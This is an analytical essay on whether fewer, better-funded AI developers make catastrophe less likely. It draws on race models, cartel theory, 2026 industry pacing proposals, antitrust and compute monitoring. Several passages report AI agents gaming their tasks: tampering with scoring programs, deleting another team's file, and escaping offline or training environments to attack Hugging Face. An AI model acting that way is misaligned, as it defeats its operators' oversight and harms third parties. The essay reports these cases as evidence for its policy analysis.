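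Today's frontier doesn't meet the condition about software, because reaching the top scores takes so much compute. The scenario is a better fit for the period a few years after a capability first appears, when training a model that has it has become cheap. Suppose five developers can build a dangerous model today and the number doubles every year. After three years there are 40, and if each carries an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 33 per cent.

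One reader of the post objected that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will. The reader expected things to get much better or much worse very quickly after that, before many people could build it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that perhaps only one able actor in a hundred would build an unaligned AGI. Laws, natural caution, or earlier accidents that had convinced people of the danger might stop the others. It would then take about 100 able actors, on average, before one went ahead, although the chance that at least one would do so already passes 50% with 69 actors.

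The objector doubted that figure. The objector had met two people who wanted to build AGI, and one of them talked of being prepared to "walk over bodies" to do it. Two conversations are weak evidence, but people who try to build AGI are not a random sample of humanity, and they may be less cautious than average. If each developer's risk is 10 per cent instead of 1, five developers create a combined risk of 41 per cent, about the same as 52 developers at 1 per cent each. A modest change in developers' caution can therefore outweigh a large change in their number.

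### The most optimistic developer decides

Extra developers can add danger even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each member relies on personal judgment, the group acts more often than it should, because any one member who overestimates the benefits can act alone.

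Suppose releasing a certain model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer independently estimates the value, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. A single developer would mistakenly release it 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

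The danger in this example comes from each developer's freedom to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage this. If the five developers released the model only when at least three of them thought it beneficial, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 3 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a single developer. Extra developers would then reduce the risk, because their errors tend to cancel out.

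Both calculations assume that each developer's risk is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Developers train similar networks on similar text, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If a shared method has a hidden flaw, several of them will probably miss it. In the extreme case where all succeed or fail together, the risk stays at 1 per cent whether there are five developers or a hundred. Treating the risks as independent therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of having fewer developers.

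The arithmetic also depends on developers being equally careful however many rivals they have. If competition led each of five developers to take a 3 per cent risk rather than 1 per cent, the total risk would be 14 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. Having fewer developers could therefore also reduce risk by more than the simple calculation shows.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

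In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how rivalry could affect how careful developers are. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

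A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m (µ in the original) sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, which is enough to bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest if m = 1, but closes only a fifth of the gap if m = 5.

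Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/m. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/m. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = m/(en), so

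risk = 1 − m/(en) if m < en, and 0 otherwise.

Extra teams increase the risk because each has less chance of winning anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams take more care. The same balancing of gain and loss gives s = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives

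risk = 1 − nm/((n + 1)k) if m < k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)mⁿ) otherwise.

If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which is what the second team expects if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its rival from competing by choosing s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster just to stay in front. Averaging over all possible gaps,

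risk = 1 − m/(e(n + 1)) if m < e,

and otherwise it is that same expression plus (m − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)mⁿ).

The table shows the probability of disaster when e = 0.5.

| What teams know | m = 1, two teams | m = 1, five teams | m = 5, two teams | m = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Everybody's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

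When m = 1, five teams are always more dangerous than two. But when m = 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

The model leaves out two sources of risk, so these numbers should not be read as forecasts. First, it assumes that any team can be completely safe by going more slowly, so a team with no rivals has no reason to take a risk and never causes a disaster. Real developers can be careful and still make a mistake, particularly with a technology that nobody fully understands. Second, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. It therefore includes the pressure that rivals put on each other but not the danger from everyone who finishes later, which the calculation with 1 per cent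 chances adds up.

### What newer models and experiments add

Later research mostly supports the idea that rivalry tends to reduce safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Having only two firms does not guarantee restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. A higher hazard, faster safety research and more concern for the future each make the firms more likely to hold back. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and holding back can both be equilibria, so one pair of firms could race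 while an identical pair holds back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has just two players, and acknowledges that the real race may have more. Models like these can explain why two rivals race, but they can't show what happens when five developers become three, the sort of change rising costs might cause.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, which suggests that developers that fall behind may take more risks. The players also responded to what their opponent had just done. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a second team that can see it is far behind gives up.

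*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game. In each round, a company can develop safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which moves it one and a half steps but increases its chance of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and nobody knows in advance when it will end. The company in front at the end takes the prize. A company two steps behind a safe rival can catch up in four rounds by developing unsafely, which makes the risk tempting.

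A setback in this game hurts only the company that took the risk, and the players are not running real companies. Still, the finding suggests a danger when developers can no longer keep up with rising costs. If they quit, there will be fewer developers and perhaps less pressure to race. But if they stay and skip tests to make up for a shortage of chips, the number of reckless developers will grow even as fewer remain at the frontier.

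### What rising cost does to the race

Rising costs could reduce n, the number of teams in the race model, though they did not visibly do so in 2026. They could also change the other parts of the model.

Rising training costs might increase m, the weight of capability, which lowers the risk in all three information cases. If a developer needs a billion-dollar training run to compete, a poorer rival can't make up the difference by skipping a few weeks of safety tests. But this applies only when rivals have very different budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all afford enormous runs, and in mid-June 2026 their best models were within four months of each other. If dropping every precaution would save one of them four months, m is about 1. If it would save only three or four weeks, m is about 5. Outsiders can only guess which value is closer, and the table shows how much the risk depends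 on m.

Enmity could rise too, because e measures only how much a developer loses when someone else wins, and debt can increase that loss even if the developers don't dislike each other. A university laboratory that comes second can still publish its results, but a company with compute commitments several times larger than its cash may not survive if customers move to a better model. Its investors would know this and might press it to release models sooner.

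Suppose rising cost cuts the field from five teams to two but doubles e from 0.5 to 1. With m = 1 and every team's capability known, the risk is 0.67 both before and after the change, because the higher stakes cancel almost all the benefit of having fewer teams. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows that counting developers is not enough to tell whether a race has become safer.

The effect of information is harder to predict. Public leaderboards give every developer a fair idea of where its rivals stand, and large data centres are hard to hide. In the table, making capabilities public raises the risk when m = 5 but lowers it when m = 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports that in a two-firm model where speeds can change over time, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, because each firm has to worry that its rival is secretly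 ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because its teams choose only once and can't react to each other.

### Whether less competition means slower progress

A smaller field of developers might move faster than a larger one, though in the race models it moves more slowly. Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can make developers skimp on safety research, and that a monopoly under a responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition. But they also point out that a few companies earning monopoly profits have more money for building powerful models than many companies with thin margins. Large developers can also use their buying power to get chips and engineers on better terms. This could produce more capable models sooner, and those models could go wrong in more ways.

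In the Cournot model, going from five companies to two quadruples what each remaining company earns before fixed costs. A merger would also combine the companies' existing chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, 1.7 times what OpenAI had alone. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it takes about four months to grow by that much.

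More money lets a company develop AI faster but doesn't necessarily give it a reason to. A monopolist could pay the extra profit to shareholders and take its time, which a company with close rivals could not. The most worrying case may be two or three rich companies with enough rivalry to hurry them and enough profit to pay for it. Rising costs will probably lead to something closer to this than to a monopoly.

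Vipra and Korinek add that companies with little competition have less reason to improve their products, including privacy safeguards. Such companies also have more to gain from lobbying, which can weaken the regulators who are supposed to enforce safety standards. But a monopolist also tends to charge more and sell less, which reduces the total risk to the public if each use of a model carries some risk.

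### When competition rewards safety

Customers often want what safety researchers want. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files needs to know that the agent won't delete them or lie about what it has done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, arguing that a customer wants "to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". If buyers can compare models on such behaviour, a developer can win business by being more careful, an incentive that a monopolist would not have.

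Public grading is another way to use competition to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine developers twice a year, partly to create reputational pressure that offsets the profit motive.

These incentives work best for faults that customers notice. A customer whose files are deleted by an agent notices at once and can buy from someone else. But a small risk of worldwide catastrophe falls almost entirely on people who never bought the product. A customer who pays more for a model with a lower risk gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so the market will supply much less of that kind of safety than people collectively want.

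Changes to developers' safety pledges show that they also face pressure to take more risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits. Some of the new versions make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

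This is probably the most direct evidence that rivalry makes frontier developers less careful, because some of them built rivalry into their rules, though a company may also blame its competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway. But it does little to support the view that a small field solves the problem, because these four companies already make up most of the frontier and were few enough to watch each other closely while they backed away.

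### Whether the best-funded developers are the most careful

If rising costs force some developers out, the effect on safety depends on which ones leave. Suppose two careful developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and three careless ones each have a 2 per cent chance, for a total risk of 6.8 per cent. If three of the five drop out, the risk falls to 1 per cent if all three are careless, but only to 4 per cent if two are careful and one is careless.

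Rising costs favor developers that can raise money. Tests and ratings can partly show whether these developers are also the careful ones, though no test measures the chance of a catastrophe.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

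The table compares the five developers for which Epoch AI has estimated compute. The safety scores are from the Future of Life Institute, which graded the developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. On its scale, A+ is 4.3 and F is 0.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Overall safety score | Grade for existential safety | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
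| OpenAI | 1.7 | 2.28 (C) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 2.01 (C) | D | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) to 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1.32 (D+) | F | no figure |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.65 (F) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The three developers with the most compute also have the three highest safety scores, which is some evidence that the leaders are more careful. However, those three rank differently on safety than on compute, and five companies are too few to establish a pattern. Among companies not in the table, the Chinese company Z.ai scored 0.88, higher than SpaceXAI, with far less money to spend. Alibaba scored 0.87, while DeepSeek and Mistral scored below 0.5.

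The variation among Google's models is evidence against a simple link between money and care. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another recent Google model, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs. Google trained all three, so its budget can't explain the differences. Nvidia isn't short of money either, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia's open-weight model among the worst performers, along with those of Z.ai and Moonshot.

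Small differences in the cheating rates mean little, because there were few scenarios. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The companies' ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads. Earlier in 2026, AISI measured cheating on hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each model. OpenAI's models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI did better than Anthropic in Gray Swan's test, but the two tests used different models, so some of the change may be real progress by OpenAI.

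Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales justify some caution, though they hardly suggest that it rigged the ranking.

A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee little harm, either, because a developer with more compute can run more agents, and more capable ones. A model that cheats on 0.8 per cent of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times, compared with about 5,100 times for a model that cheats on 50.9 per cent of ten thousand tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

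A different weakness of the safety grades is that they partly measure openness. A panel of seven experts worked from public documents and a survey of the companies. The five companies that returned the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also scored highest. Taking part is itself one of the 37 things the Future of Life Institute assesses. Careful companies may well be more willing to answer questions, but a rich company can also hire people to write good answers and long safety policies. The panel found that reassuring statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how the companies behaved.

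Grades can also change faster than budgets. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. When SpaceXAI later rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a great deal of compute moved from a developer with an F to the one with the highest grade. Judged by these grades, that was good for safety, but it happened because one company had spare chips and the other had the money to rent them, and the same market could also move compute from a higher-graded developer to a lower-graded one.

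The index has a separate grade for existential safety, which covers strategies for keeping very capable AI under control, and no company scored above a D+. Even if rising costs left only the most careful of today's developers, the remaining companies would be ones whose plans for the worst outcomes the panel called "entirely inadequate".

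## Whether fewer developers can agree on limits

A company that drops a safety pledge because its rivals made none might keep it if they all made the same promise. But each company would still gain by breaking the promise while the others kept it. If they all agreed to slow AI development, for example, a company that carried on alone would get the best model and the customers who want it. Coordination here means an agreement of this kind. It excludes conventions such as driving on the left, because a driver who breaks that rule alone is likely to crash.

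### How numbers and patience affect an agreement

Economists have studied this problem mostly in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. In the standard model, n companies sell the same product in repeated rounds, and customers buy from the cheapest. If every company charges the agreed price, each earns an equal share, π/n, of a total profit of π per round. A company that undercuts the others by a penny gets all the customers and earns almost π, but only for one round. The others then permanently cut their prices to cost, and no company makes a profit after that.

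Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth to a company today, somewhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the agreement is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)),

while breaking it is worth π. The agreement therefore lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two companies can sustain an agreement if δ, the weight they place on future profits, is at least 0.5, while five need a δ of at least 0.8. Each of the five gets a fifth of the profit by keeping the agreement but could take all of it by cheating. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the premise that fewer developers can agree more easily.

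Most companies are far more patient than the formula requires. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year and can respond to cheating within three months, δ is about 0.976 per round, which is enough to sustain a cartel of 42 companies. But the formula shows only when an agreement can last, not whether companies will reach one, because a permanent price war is also an equilibrium however patient they are.

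AI development differs from selling groceries in ways that make agreement harder. A shop can't win the grocery market for ever with one week of low prices. A developer that breaks a pact might get AI that improves itself so quickly that rivals never catch up, and their retaliation would come too late. Suppose one round of cheating wins the whole market permanently with probability w, and otherwise the rivals retaliate as before. The condition becomes

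δ(1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

No amount of patience is enough once w reaches 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two companies and 20 per cent for five.

Cheating is also harder to detect than in a price agreement, because shops display their prices, while a training run can continue for months inside a data centre. If rivals take k rounds to notice, the cheater collects the whole profit k times, and the agreement lasts only if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table shows the lowest δ that sustains an agreement in each case.

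| Companies | Rivals notice after one round | Rivals notice after four rounds | Cheating has a 15% chance of winning for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | impossible |

Having fewer companies reduces the patience needed in every column. But two companies that can hide their cheating for four rounds need more patience than five that can't, so going from five developers to two might not help if it also made them more secretive.

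Developers have a reason to keep to safety limits that cartel members lack, because breaking a limit could cause a catastrophe that kills their own staff. This makes agreement easier, since leaders who believe this have less to gain from cheating. But the developer most tempted to cheat is probably the one least convinced of the danger.

### What happens in laboratory markets

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, tested how the number of companies affects cooperation. People ran firms in Cournot markets of two, three, four or five, all under the same experimental setup. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, not what to charge. They earn most as a group by holding output down, but each can earn more for itself by producing a little more. Holding back output corresponds to holding back development in AI.

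Suppose that a total output of 100 would push the price down to cost. In the simplest version of the market, a perfect cartel would produce 50. At the Nash equilibrium, total output would be 67 with two firms, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. Huck and colleagues found some collusion between two firms, while three firms tended to produce the Nash amount. Groups of four or five firms never colluded. They typically produced at least the Nash amount, and some came close to driving the price down to cost.

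More time seems to help pairs of firms collude, but not larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated an earlier experiment in which markets that were very competitive at first slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. They got the same result with two firms, but with four, no market became permanently collusive and average output always stayed above the Nash level.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises several other experiments, most of which found more collusion when there were fewer firms. One found more collusion each time the number of firms fell, from six to four and then to two. In another, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

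If AI developers behaved like these participants, agreement would become much easier only once rising costs had reduced their number to about two. A drop from ten to five would help little. In mid-June 2026, three developers were within four months of the top, and Meta was two months behind them. The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because the participants behind several of these results, unlike the heads of AI companies, couldn't talk to each other.

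### What AI companies proposed in 2026

Developers talked a good deal about limits in the autumn of 2026, mostly in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

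OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceXAI's head, Elon Musk, both responded favourably. Having so few leaders probably helped, since three people could produce something close to an industry position within a week. But Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading start-ups could in theory have slowed down at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together.

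On 29 September, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules. Basu summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

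The companies came closer to discussing actual limits in November. Pachocki published OpenAI's record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested using it to set common limits. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's next-word predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

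Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit require proof of adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for violations. In the cartel model, companies keep their word only because the others can detect and punish cheating, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet provide for either.

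Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity works poorly as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could game it. Kaplan also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

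OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything the company released in that time, including its first reasoning models. Companies also train on different text and divide it into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

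Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially if companies responded by putting all their effort into other kinds of training. Even so, halving the speed of progress would be a large concession from companies that are racing, and the bigger problem is that they haven't agreed to it.

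The limit developers choose also affects who wins. In the cartel model, the companies are identical, so they all want the same agreement. In practice, one company leads, and rivals that accepted a freeze would be agreeing to stay behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei may be sincere, but rivals still have to ask whether they could accept the same terms while trailing.

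By early December 2026, frontier developers had made nonbinding proposals and individual promises that they could withdraw. Anthropic had promised to let in outside evaluators and had started working with them. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". Six companies had signed a joint accord on how to supervise themselves, but they had announced no binding agreement with a specific limit on ability and a penalty for exceeding it. Three months is a short time to negotiate such an agreement, so its absence is weak evidence that they can't. It does suggest that having few developers helps them start talks much more than it helps them agree to give anything up.

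### Why competition law gets in the way

Economists developed the cartel model to study price-fixing, which is illegal, and a pact to slow AI can look much the same to a court. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, such as testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The paper's list of antitrust concerns begins with restrictions on output, and it is hard to argue that a joint pause isn't one. Even an unfounded fear of being sued may stop companies from cooperating.

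The fear of antitrust action gained some basis in September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint includes Amodei's written remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get worse models for their money, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

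Praising a rival's essay in public doesn't prove an agreement. Under American law, companies that independently make the same decision have not conspired, so the plaintiffs need to show that the companies agreed. But the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives away from competitors.

Few outsiders want to give AI companies a blanket exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss when to release models could easily start discussing what to charge for them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.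 The Chamber is a business lobby and picked the panel, so the panel isn't a representative sample of antitrust experts. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

If each company adopts limits individually, as Pachocki suggested, the legal risk is probably lower, but each can abandon its limits on its own. A contract with penalties would bind the companies more firmly, but it would look more like a cartel.

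Legislation would avoid this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies wouldn't need to conspire to follow such a law, and the government would penalize those that broke it. The same law could cover five companies or fifty, although inspectors would have more work with fifty. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument, that fewer developers can agree more easily, therefore matters mainly as long as governments leave the limits to the companies.

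### Followers outside the agreement

Suppose the leading companies agree not to do a training run that would cost $1 billion, and the best-funded company outside the agreement can spend $100 million. By the usual estimate, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. The outsider could therefore afford to train an equally capable model after about 18 months, or after ten months if its budget also grew 3.5-fold a year, and it would then be ahead of every company that had kept to the agreement.

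A slower pace would also let developers outside the agreement catch up. If the leaders halved their speed and a follower seven months behind kept going at full speed, it would close the gap in 14 months. Knowing this, the leaders would be tempted to break the agreement before then.

Both calculations probably underestimate how hard it is to overtake the leaders. Followers save money by learning from the leaders' published results and training on their models' outputs. Once they catch up, they have to pay for the kind of experiments that the leaders used to do. If the leaders also stopped inventing better methods, the cost of the forbidden model would fall more slowly. A pause as long as the follower's lag would therefore leave the leaders some margin, though nobody has tested how much.

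Rising costs help here, but how long an agreement lasts depends on how much money the best-funded outsider has, not on how many companies sign. If that outsider had only $10 million and its budget stayed flat, it would need about three years, instead of 18 months, to afford the billion-dollar model. An agreement among six companies that left out only poor ones would therefore last longer than an agreement between two that left out a rich one.

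In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), acknowledges that dangerous capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories" and expects open models to come ever closer to today's frontier. Lehane also wants safety requirements to apply only to the handful of rich laboratories with the most capable models. That could work for a while, but in two years a small developer may have a model as capable as today's best. If a danger arises once models reach a certain level of capability, the rules would have to cover every developer that reaches that level, even if the frontier has moved far beyond it by then.

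### The United States and China

Some of the strongest followers are in China, where an American law or a pact between American companies would not apply. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued in August that a regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reports. This is a prediction, and American rules could make it more or less likely to come true. But the argument from cost is limited because even if training became so expensive that each country could support only one frontier developer, the two countries would still have to agree on limits.

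In the cartel model, agreement is easiest between two parties, with a threshold of only 0.5, but the other columns of the table fit the case of two governments better. Either government might believe that a decisive lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority. Either could also hide a project better than a company could, and no court could make it pay damages.

Suppose, more optimistically, that both governments would rather hold back together than win the race, so neither would gain by cheating an honest partner. Say that each values mutual restraint at 3, racing while the other holds back at 2, and a race between both at 1. Holding back while the other races is a disaster, worth −10. If p is the chance that the other government keeps its word, holding back is the better choice only when

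3p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 11/12, or about 92 per cent. These values are invented, but they show how two governments that both want a slower pace could end up racing because neither is sure enough of the other.

The US and Chinese governments have done a little to build trust. Amodei credits the White House with steps, announced around a state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down.

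Amodei wants the United States to seek further coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims are in tension. The controls help to preserve an American lead, which gives the United States something to bargain with and makes a slower pace less risky for it. But China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. A cap on how capable AI systems may become would suit China better than a limit on how fast they improve, because China could catch up once the United States reached the cap, whereas equal limits on speed would preserve the gap. The United States would prefer the limit on speed.

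Altman and Pachocki have gone further than a bilateral deal and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. High costs might make such a body more workable because fewer governments would have a frontier project to give up. If a frontier model cost $1 million, nearly every country could build one, and an agreement between the United States and China would leave most of them unrestricted.

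## Whether expensive training is easier to monitor

Any such agreement, or a law that limited training, would need inspectors. They would have a big advantage because the largest training runs need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The builder also needs permits and a lot of electricity. One gigawatt is about 3 per cent of the average load on the United Kingdom's grid, based on figures in an Epoch AI newsletter (2025).

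*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect large data centres, and inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML made.

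Their proposals included an international register of AI chips and a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs. They also warned that some data centres might be underground or inside other industrial sites, though nobody had yet shown this was possible for an AI supercomputer.

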